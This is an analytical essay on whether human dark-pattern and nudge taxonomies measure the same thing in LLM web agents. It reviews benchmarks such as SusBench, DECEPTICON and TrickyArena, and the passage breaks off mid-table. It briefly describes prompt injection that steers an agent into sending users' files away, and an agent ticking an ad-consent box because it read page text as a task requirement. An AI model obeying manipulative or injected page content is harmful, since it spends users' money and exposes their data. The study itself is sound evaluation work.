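# Do Human Manipulation Taxonomies Measure the Same Thing in Language Agents?

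## Manipulation taxonomies, language agents and what a test score claims

A manipulation taxonomy is a list of categories of manipulative influence, such as urgency or social proof, based on designs aimed at people. Researchers and regulators have long used these taxonomies to describe shopping sites, cookie banners and games, and researchers have recently begun applying them to AI agents. An agent is a language model combined with software that lets it observe and act in an environment, usually a web page. A typical test gives the agent a task on a page with one manipulative element and records whether the agent does what the element promotes. Researchers report the results under the human category names, and some benchmarks now list human scores beside the agents' scores. How much of their original meaning the names keep when applied to agents depends partly on how the categories were developed.

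### What the human lists sort by

The designer Harry Brignull coined the term "dark pattern" in 2010. It now means an interface design that steers users into choices against their own interests or intentions. By 2018, Brignull's list had grown to a dozen types, with names chosen to be memorable, such as Roach Motel, Confirmshaming and Sneak into Basket. In *Part 3* of Deceptive Patterns, his website on the subject, Brignull says that he "didn't create a rigorous classification system" and that he wanted a rallying cry.

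Academics and regulators followed with their own lists, which added more names. *An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge* (Gray, Santos and colleagues, 2024) gathered 262 patterns from the best-known lists and merged nearly all of them into a hierarchy with five strategies at the top. Obstruction makes a task harder than necessary. Sneaking hides, disguises or delays information that would have led the user to object. Interface Interference privileges some actions over others, and Forced Action requires an extra step before the user can continue. Social Engineering presents options in a way that works on the user's individual or social cognitive biases. Only the definition of Social Engineering mentions biases; the other four describe what the interface does to the user's task, information or options.

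The method behind the hierarchy matters for anyone who wants to turn it into a test. Gray and colleagues read definitions, grouped similar ones and settled disagreements by discussion. They then showed drafts to an online community of researchers, lawyers and regulators, more than ten of whom commented. They claim "face validity" for the result, meaning that people who know the field find the definitions sensible. That is a fair standard for a shared vocabulary, but it doesn't establish whether a user who falls for one Sneaking pattern is more likely to fall for another.

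Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019), in *Dark Patterns at Scale*, crawled about 11,000 shopping sites, found 1,818 instances of dark patterns and sorted them into 15 types under seven categories: sneaking, urgency, misdirection, social proof, scarcity, obstruction and forced action. They also rated each type on five attributes (asymmetric, covert, deceptive, information-hiding, restrictive) and, for 12 of the 15, named the cognitive bias that the type exploits. The biases do not match the categories. Urgency and scarcity are separate categories but exploit the same scarcity bias, while of the three types of sneaking, one exploits the default effect, one exploits the sunk cost fallacy and one has no listed bias. Mathur and colleagues used clustering software only to make millions of text fragments easier to scan, and they state that they were not looking for latent constructs.

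The agent tests also draw on two other traditions. The psychologist Robert Cialdini classified persuasion by how it gets a person to comply, and his list now has seven principles: reciprocity, consistency, social proof, authority, liking, scarcity and unity. Behavioural economists study nudges, which are changes in how options are presented that shift choices without removing options or altering incentives much. *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* (Hansen and Jespersen, 2013) sorts nudges into four types by whether they engage automatic or reflective thinking and whether they are transparent. An automatic nudge, such as a preset default, works without reflection. A reflective nudge gives the person something to consider, such as what other customers chose. Hansen later built on the distinction between automatic and reflective thinking to separate true choices from mere behaviour, but conceded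 in *Notes on the limits of nudge ethics manipulation* that such a conceptual line may oversimplify.

### One ticked box, three definitions

These lists differ in substance as well as in names. Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer (2021), in *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?*, compared 19 definitions of "dark pattern" and found four kinds of ingredient: features of the interface, the mechanism by which it affects users, the designer's role, and who gains or loses. Nine definitions mention no interface feature, eight leave out the designer and four name no mechanism. Some lists also include items that don't fit their own definitions. Brignull defined dark patterns as tricks, but his list includes Confirmshaming, where the button for declining reads something like "No thanks, I hate saving money", which doesn't trick anyone. The paper concludes that the field has a family of related concerns rather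 than a single concept.

An example shows why this matters for testing. An online shop sells laptops, and the box for adding insurance is already ticked at checkout. A buyer who leaves it ticked pays for the insurance.

Intent is hard to establish, which is a problem for anyone who calls this manipulative because the designer wanted to sell insurance to people who had not asked for it. Brignull points out in *Chapter 6* of Deceptive Patterns that once a trial on live customers shows one design to be more profitable, a business will very likely adopt it with little further discussion, so there may be no one who set out to manipulate customers. Gray and colleagues define dark patterns "regardless of the designer's intent".

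Defining a pattern by its visible features avoids that difficulty. *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of dark patterns on live websites, defines its category Preselection roughly this way. The box is already ticked, the option benefits the seller, and the buyer has not consented. Anyone can check the first two conditions on the page. Gray and colleagues include the buyer's state of mind in their pattern Bad Defaults, which they define by the user's expectation that default settings will serve the user's interest. But that expectation is only an assumption the buyer makes, and it does not explain why the buyer leaves the box ticked.

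The third way is to define the category by the bias it exploits. Mathur and colleagues write that Sneak into Basket, their type for such boxes, exploits the default effect, people's tendency to stay with preset options out of inertia. This is a causal hypothesis about the target's mind, and it can be false even when the other two descriptions are true. The buyer may have wanted insurance, or may never have scrolled that far. If an agent does the shopping, the designer's intent and the box stay the same, but the claim about inertia was about people, so someone has to establish it separately for the agent.

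In practice, classifications mix the three bases. The *Preselection* entry on Deceptive Patterns uses all of them within a few lines. It describes an option that is already selected, gives the purpose as "in order to influence their decision-making", and names the default effect as the means. The five classifications put the insurance box in different categories.

| Taxonomy | Sorts by | Where the ticked insurance box goes |
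|---|---|---|
| Brignull, Deceptive Patterns | Recognisable trick | Preselection |
| Gray and colleagues | What the interface does to the user's task, information or options | Bad Defaults (Interface Interference) or Sneak into Basket (Sneaking) |
| Mathur and colleagues | Shop practice, with attributes and a bias | Sneak into Basket (sneaking), default effect |
| Cialdini | Route to compliance | No clear place |
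| Hansen and Jespersen | Kind of thinking engaged, and transparency | Automatic nudge |

Benchmark builders have to choose among these bases, knowingly or not. Guo and colleagues merged Hidden Costs (fees that appear at the last step) and Hidden Subscription (a recurring charge presented as a one-time payment) into one category, Hidden Information, because the two look alike and need similar code. That is reasonable when sorting by features. But Mathur and colleagues tie Hidden Costs to the sunk cost fallacy and Hidden Subscription to no bias, so a score for the merged category averages two patterns that may have little in common in how they influence people, let alone agents.

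### How an agent reads and uses a page

Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, examined several web agents and found the same cycle of observing, planning and acting in each. The software collects data from the browser, puts them into a prompt with the user's goal and some standing instructions, and sends the prompt to the language model. The model returns the next action, such as a click on a particular button, and an automation tool carries it out in the browser. The cycle repeats on the changed page until the model judges that it has reached the goal.

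Agents differ in their observation format, which is the version of a page they receive. Some get a screenshot, sometimes with labels drawn over the buttons. Others get the page's code, often compressed to the parts that the software treats as important. Others get the accessibility tree, an abbreviated description of the page that browsers generate for assistive technology such as screen readers. Many get a mixture. The tick in the insurance box might reach one agent as a few dark pixels and another as the word "checked" in a line of code. It might not reach a third at all, if the compression dropped that word. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, note that people find their way around a page by contrast, colour and layout, whereas agents that work from code tend to take the page's elements in the order the code lists them.

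Two related subjects are easy to confuse with this one. In the first, the AI system manipulates a person instead of being the target itself. Guo and colleagues mention DarkBench, which tests whether chatbots flatter users or pose as human-like companions, and studies in which models asked to write a website added dark patterns unprompted.

The other related problem is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in content that the agent will read, such as a hidden line telling it to send the user's files elsewhere. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes injection from nudges by origin, treating injection as a hostile intrusion and nudges as part of the ordinary interface design that an agent encounters during normal tasks. The distinction is less clear when a dark pattern consists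 of words. Tang and colleagues describe an agent running on GPT-4o that was asked to subscribe to a content creator. A confusingly worded checkbox led it to conclude that the subscription required consent to personalised advertising, and it ticked the box. The wording was a Trick Question, a type of dark pattern already on Brignull's list, but the agent also took text on the page as a requirement of its task, which is close to how injection works.

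### From behaviour to a score

Test-makers in psychology and education use specific terms to separate what a respondent does from what the tester concludes. The construct is the property they want to measure but cannot observe directly, such as a person's tendency to accept defaults. An item is one test situation with one scoring rule. The checkout page becomes an item once someone decides what counts as a pass. For Bad Defaults, Tang and colleagues count a pass when the respondent changes the preset option. The avoidance rate is the share of scored trials in which the respondent did not do what the manipulative element promotes. Testers often also fit a statistical model that represents the construct as a latent trait, an unobserved quantity that varies between respondents and affects their chance of passing each item.

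In this vocabulary, a conclusion drawn from a test score is valid to the extent that evidence supports it, so the same test can be good for one purpose and useless for another. Ersoy and colleagues report that six agents, tested with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, fell for a single dark pattern 41% of the time on average. We can treat this figure as a count of behaviour on those pages without assuming anything about the agents' psychology. A customer whose agent bought an unwanted warranty has lost the money whatever went on inside the agent. It takes more evidence to conclude that the agents have a weakness for defaults, and still more to conclude that it is the same weakness people have.

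Suppose that shoppers leave the pre-ticked insurance box ticked in 40 of 100 checkouts, and an agent does the same, so both have an avoidance rate of 60%. Suppose also that when the box on the same page starts empty, the shoppers tick it in 5 of 100 checkouts and the agent in 38, perhaps because the agent treats "protect your purchase" as sound advice. The preset tick then moved the shoppers by 35 percentage points and the agent by 2. Two respondents can therefore take the promoted action at the same rate but differ widely in susceptibility, the tendency to be moved by the manipulative element.

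### Three questions inside one

Whether human taxonomies measure the same thing in agents is three separate questions, each of which also arises when comparing one agent with another.

An agent may not receive the same stimulus as a person. A screenshot, a page's code and the page a person sees on screen are different inputs, and an element that is prominent in one may be faint or missing in another. Even the attributes in the taxonomies are defined for a human viewer. Mathur and colleagues rate Sneak into Basket as not covert because users can see the extra product in the cart. Whether an agent can see it depends on what page content its software passes to the model. If the manipulative element never reaches the model, a perfect avoidance rate is no evidence of resistance.

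A person and an agent may respond to a manipulative design in the same way for different reasons, so a category may not pick out the same trait in both. Suppose an agent does detect a pre-ticked box and leaves it ticked. A person may do this from inertia or to save the effort of comparing options. An agent may do it because it takes the ticked box for something the user has already decided, or because its instructions reward finishing the task quickly. Halimeh and colleagues compare agents' reasoning settings with automatic and reflective thinking only at the level of observable behaviour, and do not claim that agents have either system. A category name used in that way describes the page and does not identify the trait behind the response. The trait is not settled for people either, since neither Gray and colleagues nor Mathur and colleagues derived their categories from data on which people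 fall for which designs. If a category does correspond to one trait, respondents who fail one of its items should tend to fail the others. A tester can check this separately for people and for agents.

Even if an item measures the same trait in people and agents, their scores may not be on the same scale. The insurance item, for example, might be harder for agents for an irrelevant reason, such as a checkbox so small that their clicks miss it. An avoidance rate of 60% would then indicate more resistance in an agent than in a person, and a ranking of the two by raw score would be wrong. Measurement invariance is the condition that rules out such distortions, and statisticians can test for it if they have enough items and respondents.

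## What direct comparisons of people and agents have found

Since 2025, several groups of researchers have tested people and agents on the same manipulative tasks, with different results. One group found the two about equally good at avoiding dark patterns. Another found that dark patterns work roughly twice as often on agents as on people. A third reports that agents are easier to sway than people when choosing between options, although its own figures support this for only some models and some nudges. Tang and colleagues also tested people, but their study is more informative about why agents fail than about how often they do. The agents in all these comparisons ran on models from 2025 or earlier.

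### Near-equal scores on live shopping sites

Guo and colleagues built SusBench on 55 working consumer websites. A browser extension adds a dark pattern to the page as it loads, so the respondent encounters it during an ordinary task, such as adding a jacket to the basket or booking a bus. The benchmark has 123 of these insertions in nine categories, and 313 tasks that lead to them. The researchers recruited 29 people with a median age of 25, told them the study was a simulated shopping experiment, and had each complete 10 to 20 tasks. Afterwards, 25 of the 29 said they believed the patterns came from the websites themselves, which strengthens the study because people who suspect such a test are on their guard.

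Five agents took the same tasks. Three used Browser Use, open-source agent software that gives the model both a screenshot and elements extracted from the page's code, running GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. The other two, Anthropic's Computer Use with Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent, which is based on GPT-4o, received only screenshots. The researchers dropped trials in which the person or agent never reached the pattern or never responded to it (3.5% for people, 6.4% to 12.8% for agents). In the remaining trials, people avoided the pattern 67.5% of the time and agents 62.4% to 68.3%. A higher rate means more resistance, as the paper's figure caption and scoring templates show, although one sentence in the paper defines avoidance backwards.

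| Category in SusBench | Avoidance rate, people (%) | Avoidance rate, five agents (%) |
|---|---|---|
| False Hierarchy | 100.0 | 95.2–100.0 |
| Forced Action | 91.7 | 82.9–91.7 |
| Fake Social Proof | 90.9 | 92.6–93.9 |
| Pop-Up Ad | 86.2 | 65.5–100.0 |
| Confirm Shaming | 85.3 | 82.9–97.1 |
| Disguised Ad | 60.0 | 45.2–83.9 |
| Trick Wording | 46.7 | 34.1–52.3 |
| Preselection | 44.1 | 13.3–36.7 |
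| Hidden Information | 17.6 | 8.3–14.7 |

People and agents found largely the same categories easy and the same ones hard. Guo and colleagues conclude that the two perform comparably and suggest that agents could stand in for people in early tests of deceptive designs. They caution that their participants were young, well educated and used to shopping online.

### How much the equal averages can bear

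To support "comparable", Guo and colleagues used a logistic regression to estimate the chance of avoiding a pattern from its category and from whether people or one of the five agents faced it. They detected no overall difference between these six "operators" (p = .18). If all six were equally good, chance would still produce differences at least this large about 18% of the time. The gaps between operators did vary across categories by more than chance would explain (p < .001). But when the researchers compared operators two at a time within each category, none of the 135 differences was statistically significant.

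A test can miss a real difference because it has too little data, and the cells in this table are small. Working backwards from the ± figure beside each rate gives roughly 30 to 45 trials in most cells. The human rate of 44.1% on Preselection, for example, is 15 trials out of 34. For two cells of that size with rates near 50%, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 24 percentage points. Even if people and an agent had scored the same, the data would be compatible with the agent being 24 points better or worse. Cutting the margin to ten points would take around 190 trials per cell.

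Correcting for 135 comparisons makes the threshold for significance even stricter. The correction is sensible because that many uncorrected tests would produce several false positives, but it means that a gap in the middle of the scale must reach about 44 points to count as significant. Browser Use with Gemini 2.5 Pro avoided Preselection in 13.3% of trials, 31 points below people, a gap that would pass the usual threshold if tested alone. All five agents scored below people on both Preselection, where they averaged about 25%, and Hidden Information. These may be real differences that the study was too small to confirm.

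The significant interaction is not conclusive either, because it covers all six operators at once and could come entirely from differences among the agents. Some of it probably does, since the agents' results on pop-ups and disguised ads differed sharply depending on what page information they received. An overall rate also depends on the mix of tasks. GPT-5 came within a point of people overall, but it scored about nine points higher on Confirm Shaming and about nine points lower on Hidden Information, so it would have scored below people on a benchmark with more hidden fees and fewer guilt-inducing buttons.

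SusBench also has no control pages, which would present the same tasks without the pattern, so its avoidance rates do not measure susceptibility.

### A forty-point gap with control pages

Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) did include control pages in *DECEPTICON*, a benchmark of 700 tasks that they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026 under the title *How Dark Patterns Manipulate Web Agents*. Of these tasks, 600 run on artificial shopping, booking and telecom websites that language models generated, and 100 run on archived copies of real sites. Each generated task has a control version of the page without the dark pattern. The six categories of dark pattern follow Mathur and colleagues, with urgency and scarcity merged.

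Six agents attempted each task ten times, with at most 15 steps per attempt. Four used the same simple agent software and differed only in the model: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fifth combined Claude Sonnet 4 with an agent called Magnitude, and the sixth combined OpenAI's o3 with Browser Use. The researchers recruited 200 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and gave them the same instructions and pages as the agents, without warning them about dark patterns. The participants completed 600 trials on the generated sites and 1,000 on the archived ones.

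On the generated sites, the patterns worked on agents in 59.6% (o3) to 78.5% (GPT-4o) of trials and on people in 31.0%. The figures were similar on the archived sites, at 55.0% to 71.4% for agents and 33.4% for people, so the gap is not limited to artificial pages. On the control pages, neither people nor agents ever took the promoted action, and the agents completed at least 98.7% of the tasks, so they were clearly able to do what the user asked. With the patterns in place, the success rate fell from 100% to 26.2% for GPT-5 and from 100% to 81.0% for people.

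| Category in DECEPTICON | Pattern worked, people (%) | Pattern worked, six agents (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | 54.5 | 50.0–86.2 |
| Obstruction | 44.0 | 85.7–100.0 |
| Forced Action | 33.8 | 45.5–72.2 |
| Misdirection | 23.3 | 47.4–65.6 |
| Urgency | 22.7 | 50.0–87.5 |
| Social Proof | 17.7 | 60.0–94.1 |

A gap of forty points with 600 human trials is far too large to be chance, but the human figures for each category are less precise than the paper reports. Its margins of about ±2 points would fit 600 trials per category, whereas participants completed 600 across all six. With about 100 trials per category, the standard error is closer to 4 or 5 points. The social proof result holds anyway, because even the most resistant agent gave in more than three times as often as people did. For sneaking, o3 on Browser Use did slightly better than people, but with the larger error that difference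 could be chance.

The zeros on the control pages show that the agents did not take the promoted action by accident or incompetence. But a rate of exactly zero for six agents and for people suggests that in many tasks, removing the pattern also removed the thing it promoted. For example, if a site adds a vase to an order of flowers, a control page without the vase can't show how many respondents would have bought one unprompted.

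The human results in the two benchmarks are almost the same. People avoided 67.5% of the patterns in SusBench and 69.0% of those in DECEPTICON's generated tasks, although one group worked in a university meeting room and the other online. Agents avoided about two thirds in SusBench and 21.5% to 40.4% in DECEPTICON. The benchmarks use different categories and weights, so the similar human results may be partly coincidence. Still, the difference to explain is mostly between the two sets of agent results.

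### Choosing between similar options

A third line of work measures how far a cue shifts a choice, which is closer to susceptibility than a raw failure rate is. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduces ABxLab, software that alters a web page before the agent sees it. The agent starts with two products of the same kind open in separate browser tabs and is told to add the best one to the cart. In a third of the trials, the pages carry no nudge. In the rest, one page has an added sentence, such as a claim that the product is a best seller, that the review site Wirecutter has made it its top pick, or that the offer ends within the hour. Each of 17 models completed 1,500 trials, based on 50 product pairs and ten sentences, and received the pages as code without screenshots. Thirty people made 50 choices each from the same set.

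A nudge raised people's chance of choosing the favoured product by 9.9 percentage points. Its effect on the models ranged from −4.0 points (GPT-4o Mini) to +37.2 (Claude Sonnet 4), with GPT-5 at +13.4. Cherep and colleagues write that the agents' biases "exceed human susceptibility across all measured dimensions", but for nudges this holds for only eight of the 17 models, and several of the others barely reacted. The human figure is rough, since it comes from 30 people and is only just statistically distinguishable from zero.

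Their broader claim relies on results for ratings and prices. The model o4 Mini was 81.2 points more likely to choose a product when it had the higher rating, compared with 5.0 points for people. The difference is large, but an agent told to find the best product has a fairly good reason to follow ratings, so it is odd to count this as the same weakness as believing a "limited edition" label.

The researchers tested only agents, not people, under the conditions that produced the study's largest nudge effects. When they used pairs with equal ratings and also set the prices equal, the effect rose from 13.4 to 53.3 points for GPT-5, from 7.7 to 48.4 for o3 and from 30.7 to 62.1 for GPT-4o. People might also rely more on a best-seller label when two pairs of headphones are otherwise equal. The result shows that an agent's sensitivity to a nudge depends heavily on what other reasons the page gives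 for choosing a product. It also depends on the user's instructions. In a follow-up with six models, telling the agent that the user distrusted expert recommendations almost eliminated the effect of expert endorsements, and telling it that the user valued such recommendations made it follow the endorsements nearly every time.

*LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, compared eight older models with people in a game of hidden prizes. The player chooses one of several baskets and can use points to look at some of the contents first. The study used existing data for the human players. When the game offered one basket as the default, people ended up with that basket 88% of the time, compared with 51% without the offer. GPT-4o, o3-Mini and Claude 3 Haiku had rates close to people's without the offer, but took the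 default every time it was offered. When the game suggested a basket at the start, people took it in 37% of trials and the models in 62% to 99%.

Whether "hypersensitivity" is the right word for this depends on the nudge. The default was always the basket with the most prizes in total, and accepting it saved the points spent on looking. With a default, GPT-4o's average earnings rose from 162.7 to 179.5 points, close to the 183.6 of perfect play, while people's rose from 160.9 to 174.9. Always accepting the default was the better strategy in that part of the game. The early suggestions are stronger evidence of a weakness, because the suggested basket was random. Without a suggestion, GPT-4o and people both earned about 171 points. With one, GPT-4o fell below 159, while people stayed at 172. Results were mixed for suggestions made after the player had chosen. Gemini 1.5 Flash and o3-Mini switched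 less often than people did (13% and 15%, against 34%).

### A test of models from 2026

Models have changed a good deal since these comparisons. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested agents running on 2026 models, though on new tasks and without a human group. The agents shopped in nine simulated marketplaces according to a user's preferences and firm requirements, and in each task exactly one product was best on every count. In the control versions, agents on five models bought that product 78.6% of the time. With eight common steering practices switched on, including sponsored listings, late-appearing costs and popularity cues, they bought it only 17.3% of the time. The strongest of the five, GPT-5.6-Sol at its low reasoning setting, fell from 91.0% to 53.8%.

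Li and colleagues also switched on the practices one at a time for GPT-5.6-Sol in their general-retail marketplace, with 60 attempts for each. Sponsored placement alone cut its success rate from 100% to 63.3%. Scarcity and social proof together cut it to 98.3%, a single failure. The task had changed along with the model, so this result doesn't show that the newer model is immune to social proof. These agents had criteria that identified one right answer, and every popularity cue they saw was true.

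### Social proof points both ways

The two dark-pattern benchmarks disagree most sharply on social proof. Three models appear in both, so their results can be compared directly. The table reverses the SusBench rates so that both columns show how often the respondent did what the pattern promotes.

| Respondent | Guo and colleagues, SusBench (%) | Cuvin and colleagues, DECEPTICON (%) |
|---|---|---|
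| People | 9.1 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5 | 6.7 | 88.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1 | 93.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.1 and 6.7 (two agents) | 94.1 |

SusBench found that agents resist social proof about as well as people do, which suggests that it is among the least serious risks for someone choosing a shopping agent. In DECEPTICON, by contrast, social proof is the least effective category against people but the second most effective against agents, and it shows the widest gap between the two. The human rate differs by less than nine points between the two benchmarks, while the rates for the three models differ by more than eighty.

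Small samples cannot account for this. SusBench has only about 30 social-proof trials per agent, but two failures in 30 are not compatible with a true rate near 90%. The benchmarks also use different agent software, which may contribute, but 60.0% of the social-proof patterns in DECEPTICON still worked on o3 when it ran on Browser Use, the software behind three of the SusBench agents.

The social proof items in the two tests look quite different. The SusBench template is a pop-up offering a protection plan that the user never asked for, with a claim that 99% of customers add it and a button to decline. DECEPTICON's category covers messages about how many people are viewing or buying a product, and testimonials of doubtful origin. When Cuvin and colleagues later tried to protect their agents, they told them to pick another item without such a message, which suggests that the messages appear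 beside products the agent has to choose between. Refusing an unwanted extra is a different task from choosing among products that all fit the request, and ABxLab showed that an agent can put a lot of weight on a cue when it has little else to go on. But people faced the same change of task, and their results hardly changed. An explanation has to account for this as well as for why the same models look able to resist social proof nearly always in one test and rarely in the other.

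## How test items are built and what in them distorts the comparison

The test items may partly explain the conflicting results on social proof. To build an item, a researcher turns a definition into a page, gives the respondent a task and decides which clicks count as failure. The agent's software then determines how much of the page the model receives. Any of these steps can introduce an item-level artifact, a feature of a single item that is unrelated to the construct but changes the result for one group.

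### From a definition to a page

Some categories have to change before anyone can test them. Forced Action requires everyone to take an extra step, so it can't separate respondents who resist from those who don't. Both benchmarks therefore make the step avoidable. In SusBench, a message gives the impression that the user has to download an app, but a less obvious button lets them continue on the web. Cuvin and colleagues state that in their version the respondent can always bypass the forced action. The score therefore depends partly on how well the respondent searches for a way around it. Guo and colleagues also left out Nagging, which has no definable interface structure, and patterns that work without any explicit action by the user. The nine categories they kept are those that suit a click-based test, which may not be the most harmful ones.

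Guo and colleagues built each item by filling in a template that described the deceptive element and giving it to a language model, along with simplified code from a real page. The model wrote a script to insert the element, and a researcher corrected the script until the element looked and worked like part of the site. A good item took about half an hour to make.

The published templates for False Hierarchy, Fake Social Proof and Preselection all offer a protection plan. The first makes the accept button more prominent, the second claims that 99% of customers buy the plan, and the third has the plan already selected. Agents avoided False Hierarchy and Fake Social Proof in at least 92.6% of trials but Preselection in at most 36.7%. The first two templates make the respondent press a button, and refusing takes one click, just like accepting. A preselected plan, however, goes through unless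 the respondent removes it. Agents may therefore score low more because inaction counts as failure than because they have a human-like attachment to defaults. People's scores also drop on Preselection, to 44.1%, so this difference in item design may account for some of the similarity between people and agents.

Researchers sometimes also rewrite the explanation attached to a category. Cuvin and colleagues suggest that urgency may cause agents "to proceed with less reasoning", by analogy with a hurried shopper. One of their examples suggests the opposite. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to buy the best air fryer on a site where a pop-up urged it to secure Air Fryer B before it disappeared. With 256 tokens (word fragments) for reasoning, the model dismissed the pop-up as "classic marketing" and chose a different air fryer. With about 16,000 tokens, it also closed the pop-up at first, but later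 reasoned that the promotion might be a clue to a worthwhile product and bought Air Fryer B. Here the message succeeded because the model reasoned about it for longer, though a single trace can't establish how urgency usually works on agents.

*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study of how agents influence one another, had to redefine coercion substantially to apply it to agents. Its definitions of persuasion and deception carry over from people fairly easily: persuasion supplies arguments or framings that the target takes into its reasoning, and deception supplies false premises. Coercion is harder because a threat to a person usually works through harm that the person would feel. Smith and colleagues accept that agents may have no such experience, so they define the harm in terms of what an agent depends on to function, such as completing its task, having its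 tools or scoring well on its performance metrics. This is a reasonable choice, since the category might otherwise not apply to agents at all. But a threat to a performance metric and a threat of injury share only a general structure, so scores on two such items can't go on one scale just because both are called "coercion".

### Whether DECEPTICON's items favour people

DECEPTICON's 600 generated items raise a different concern, because an agent helped make them. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the basic websites, and an agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro added the dark patterns, working from descriptions and images in earlier research on people. Another agent then attempted each task, which confirmed that it was solvable, and the generator could use the record of the attempt to make a harder version in the next round. After many rounds, the items would be tuned to agents' weaknesses, so it would not be surprising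 if people did better on them.

Cuvin and colleagues ran only one round to avoid this. In their published algorithm, the generator works from the record of the previous round's attempt, which doesn't exist in the first round. If they followed the algorithm as written, the agent's mistakes never shaped the patterns. Human reviewers then cut 1,990 candidates to 600, checking that the pattern worked as intended, that the task was solvable and that the item did not repeat another. The stated criteria did not include whether the agent had fallen for the pattern.

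We can use the benchmark's 100 archived websites to check whether the generated items are unfairly hard for agents, because companies designed the archived patterns for human customers. Averaged over the six agents, patterns worked in 71% of trials on the generated sites and 66% on the archived ones. For people, the rates were 31% and 33%. The gap between agents and people is smaller on the archived sites (33 points rather than 40), as we would expect if the generated items were unfairly hard.

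However, the two sets contain different mixes of patterns. Sneaking, the category in which people do worst, makes up 45% of the archived items but only 15% of the generated ones. If the patterns in each category worked as often on archived sites as on generated ones, the archived mix would work on agents 68% of the time and on people 40% of the time, a gap of 28 points. The actual gap on the archived items is slightly larger, at 33 points, so the comparison gives no sign that generation biased the items against agents.

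Cuvin and colleagues found the archived patterns with an automated crawler and a classifier based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and people then confirmed them. The sample probably overrepresents patterns that a language model can recognise, so this check is imperfect.

### What reaches the model

Two of the SusBench agents, Browser Use and Anthropic's Computer Use, ran on Claude Sonnet 4, but only Browser Use added labelled elements from the page's code to the screenshot.

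| Avoidance rate (%) | Claude Sonnet 4, labelled elements and screenshot | Claude Sonnet 4, screenshot only | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised Ad | 46.7 | 83.9 | 60.0 |
| Pop-Up Ad | 93.1 | 65.5 | 86.2 |
| All nine categories | 66.0 | 62.4 | 67.5 |

The overall rates differ by less than four points, but with labelled elements the model was good at dismissing pop-ups and poor at spotting disguised ads, while with screenshots alone the reverse was true. A benchmark made up only of disguised ads would rank the agent with labelled elements below people and the agent with only screenshots above them.

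Three of the researchers looked through the items and traces for an explanation and found that most of the pop-ups that caught respondents had close buttons that were hard to see. On the UPS website, for example, the button was a faint mark in the top right corner. Browser Use found this button in the page's code and drew a box around it, so the model received it as a clearly marked option. The screenshot-only agents had to find it in the image.

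The boxes had the opposite effect on disguised ads. On the Starbucks site, a fake button with the word "Advertisement" in small print above it appeared near the real checkout button. Browser Use drew its box around the fake button but not the word, which may have led the model to treat the ad as an ordinary button. The model could still have read the word in the screenshot that Browser Use supplied, but the labels probably drew its attention to the button alone. The agents that took in the whole screenshot had a better chance of connecting the word to the button.

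The other agents fit this account. OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent, the other screenshot-only agent, had the same two rates as Anthropic's. Browser Use with Gemini 2.5 Pro avoided 45.2% of disguised ads and 96.6% of pop-ups. But each of these rates comes from only about 30 trials. Both gaps between the two Claude agents would be statistically significant if tested alone, but neither is significant after correcting for 135 comparisons. Browser Use also differs from Computer Use in more than its observation format, so the boxes may not be the only cause.

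Cuvin and colleagues varied the format more directly, using the open model GLM-4.5V. Dark patterns worked on it 65.0% of the time when it received screenshots with labelled elements and 45.0% when it received only the accessibility tree. It completed a similar share of tasks either way (46.7% and 41.7%). The percentages are consistent with a sample of 60 tasks, which would give the 20-point difference a margin of error of about 17 points. The researchers suggest that some patterns depend on visual cues missing from the accessibility tree.

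### Changing one pop-up at a time

Ersoy and colleagues built a test site, TrickyArena, that makes such changes easier to control. It has a shop, a news site, a streaming service and a health portal, with 14 dark patterns that a tester can switch on and off. The researchers ran six agents on 88 combinations of a task and a single pattern, three times each. The average susceptibility of 41% comes from these runs, which all used GPT-4o. The study had no human group.

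Three of the agents could run with or without screenshots, and all three completed fewer tasks with them. With screenshots, Browser Use and the academic agent WebArena also fell for more dark patterns, but the commercial agent DoBrowser fell for fewer. Adding screenshots therefore has no fixed effect on susceptibility, and much depends on how the software uses them.

The researchers then made eight variants of one pop-up, which offered a free trial and hid the button for refusing it behind "more options". Some variants changed mainly the code, such as by replacing text with pictures of the same text or removing the labels used by screen readers. Others changed button sizes and positions, or both code and appearance. Three of the six agents had always failed the task and never fallen for the original pop-up, and the variants changed neither result. The other three completed fewer tasks, and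 their susceptibility fell or stayed the same. When only the pop-up's appearance changed, DoBrowser stopped falling for it but also stopped completing the task.

With one pop-up and three runs per variant, these results only illustrate the problem, but they point to an artifact that would be easy to miss in a human study. A shopper would hardly notice that the words on a button are an image, but an agent that reads the page's code may find a button with no label. If the agent fails to accept the offer because it can't use the button, this flaw in the test item would make it look more resistant to manipulation than it is.

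Agents can also do things on a page that people can't. Ersoy and colleagues asked Browser Use, running without screenshots, for the first sentence of a news article. The agent ignored an advertisement asking for donations when that was the only dark pattern, but clicked "donate now" when three pop-up patterns were also switched on. The recording showed that it was opening several pop-ups at once and clicking on elements behind them without closing them. The researchers suspect that the software had either dropped the pop-ups when it compressed the code or filled the prompt with so much pop-up code that the model lost track. Either way, the click is weak evidence that the appeal for donations was persuasive.

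### Agents that fail before they can be fooled

An agent can also avoid a dark pattern because it lacks the skill to do the task. Ersoy and colleagues sorted their results by whether the agent completed the task and whether it fell for the pattern, which makes it possible to calculate the last column below.

| Agent in TrickyArena, running on GPT-4o | Fell for the pattern, all trials (%) | Completed the task (%) | Fell for the pattern, completed trials (%) |
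|---|---|---|---|
| Skyvern | 72 | 56 | 72 |
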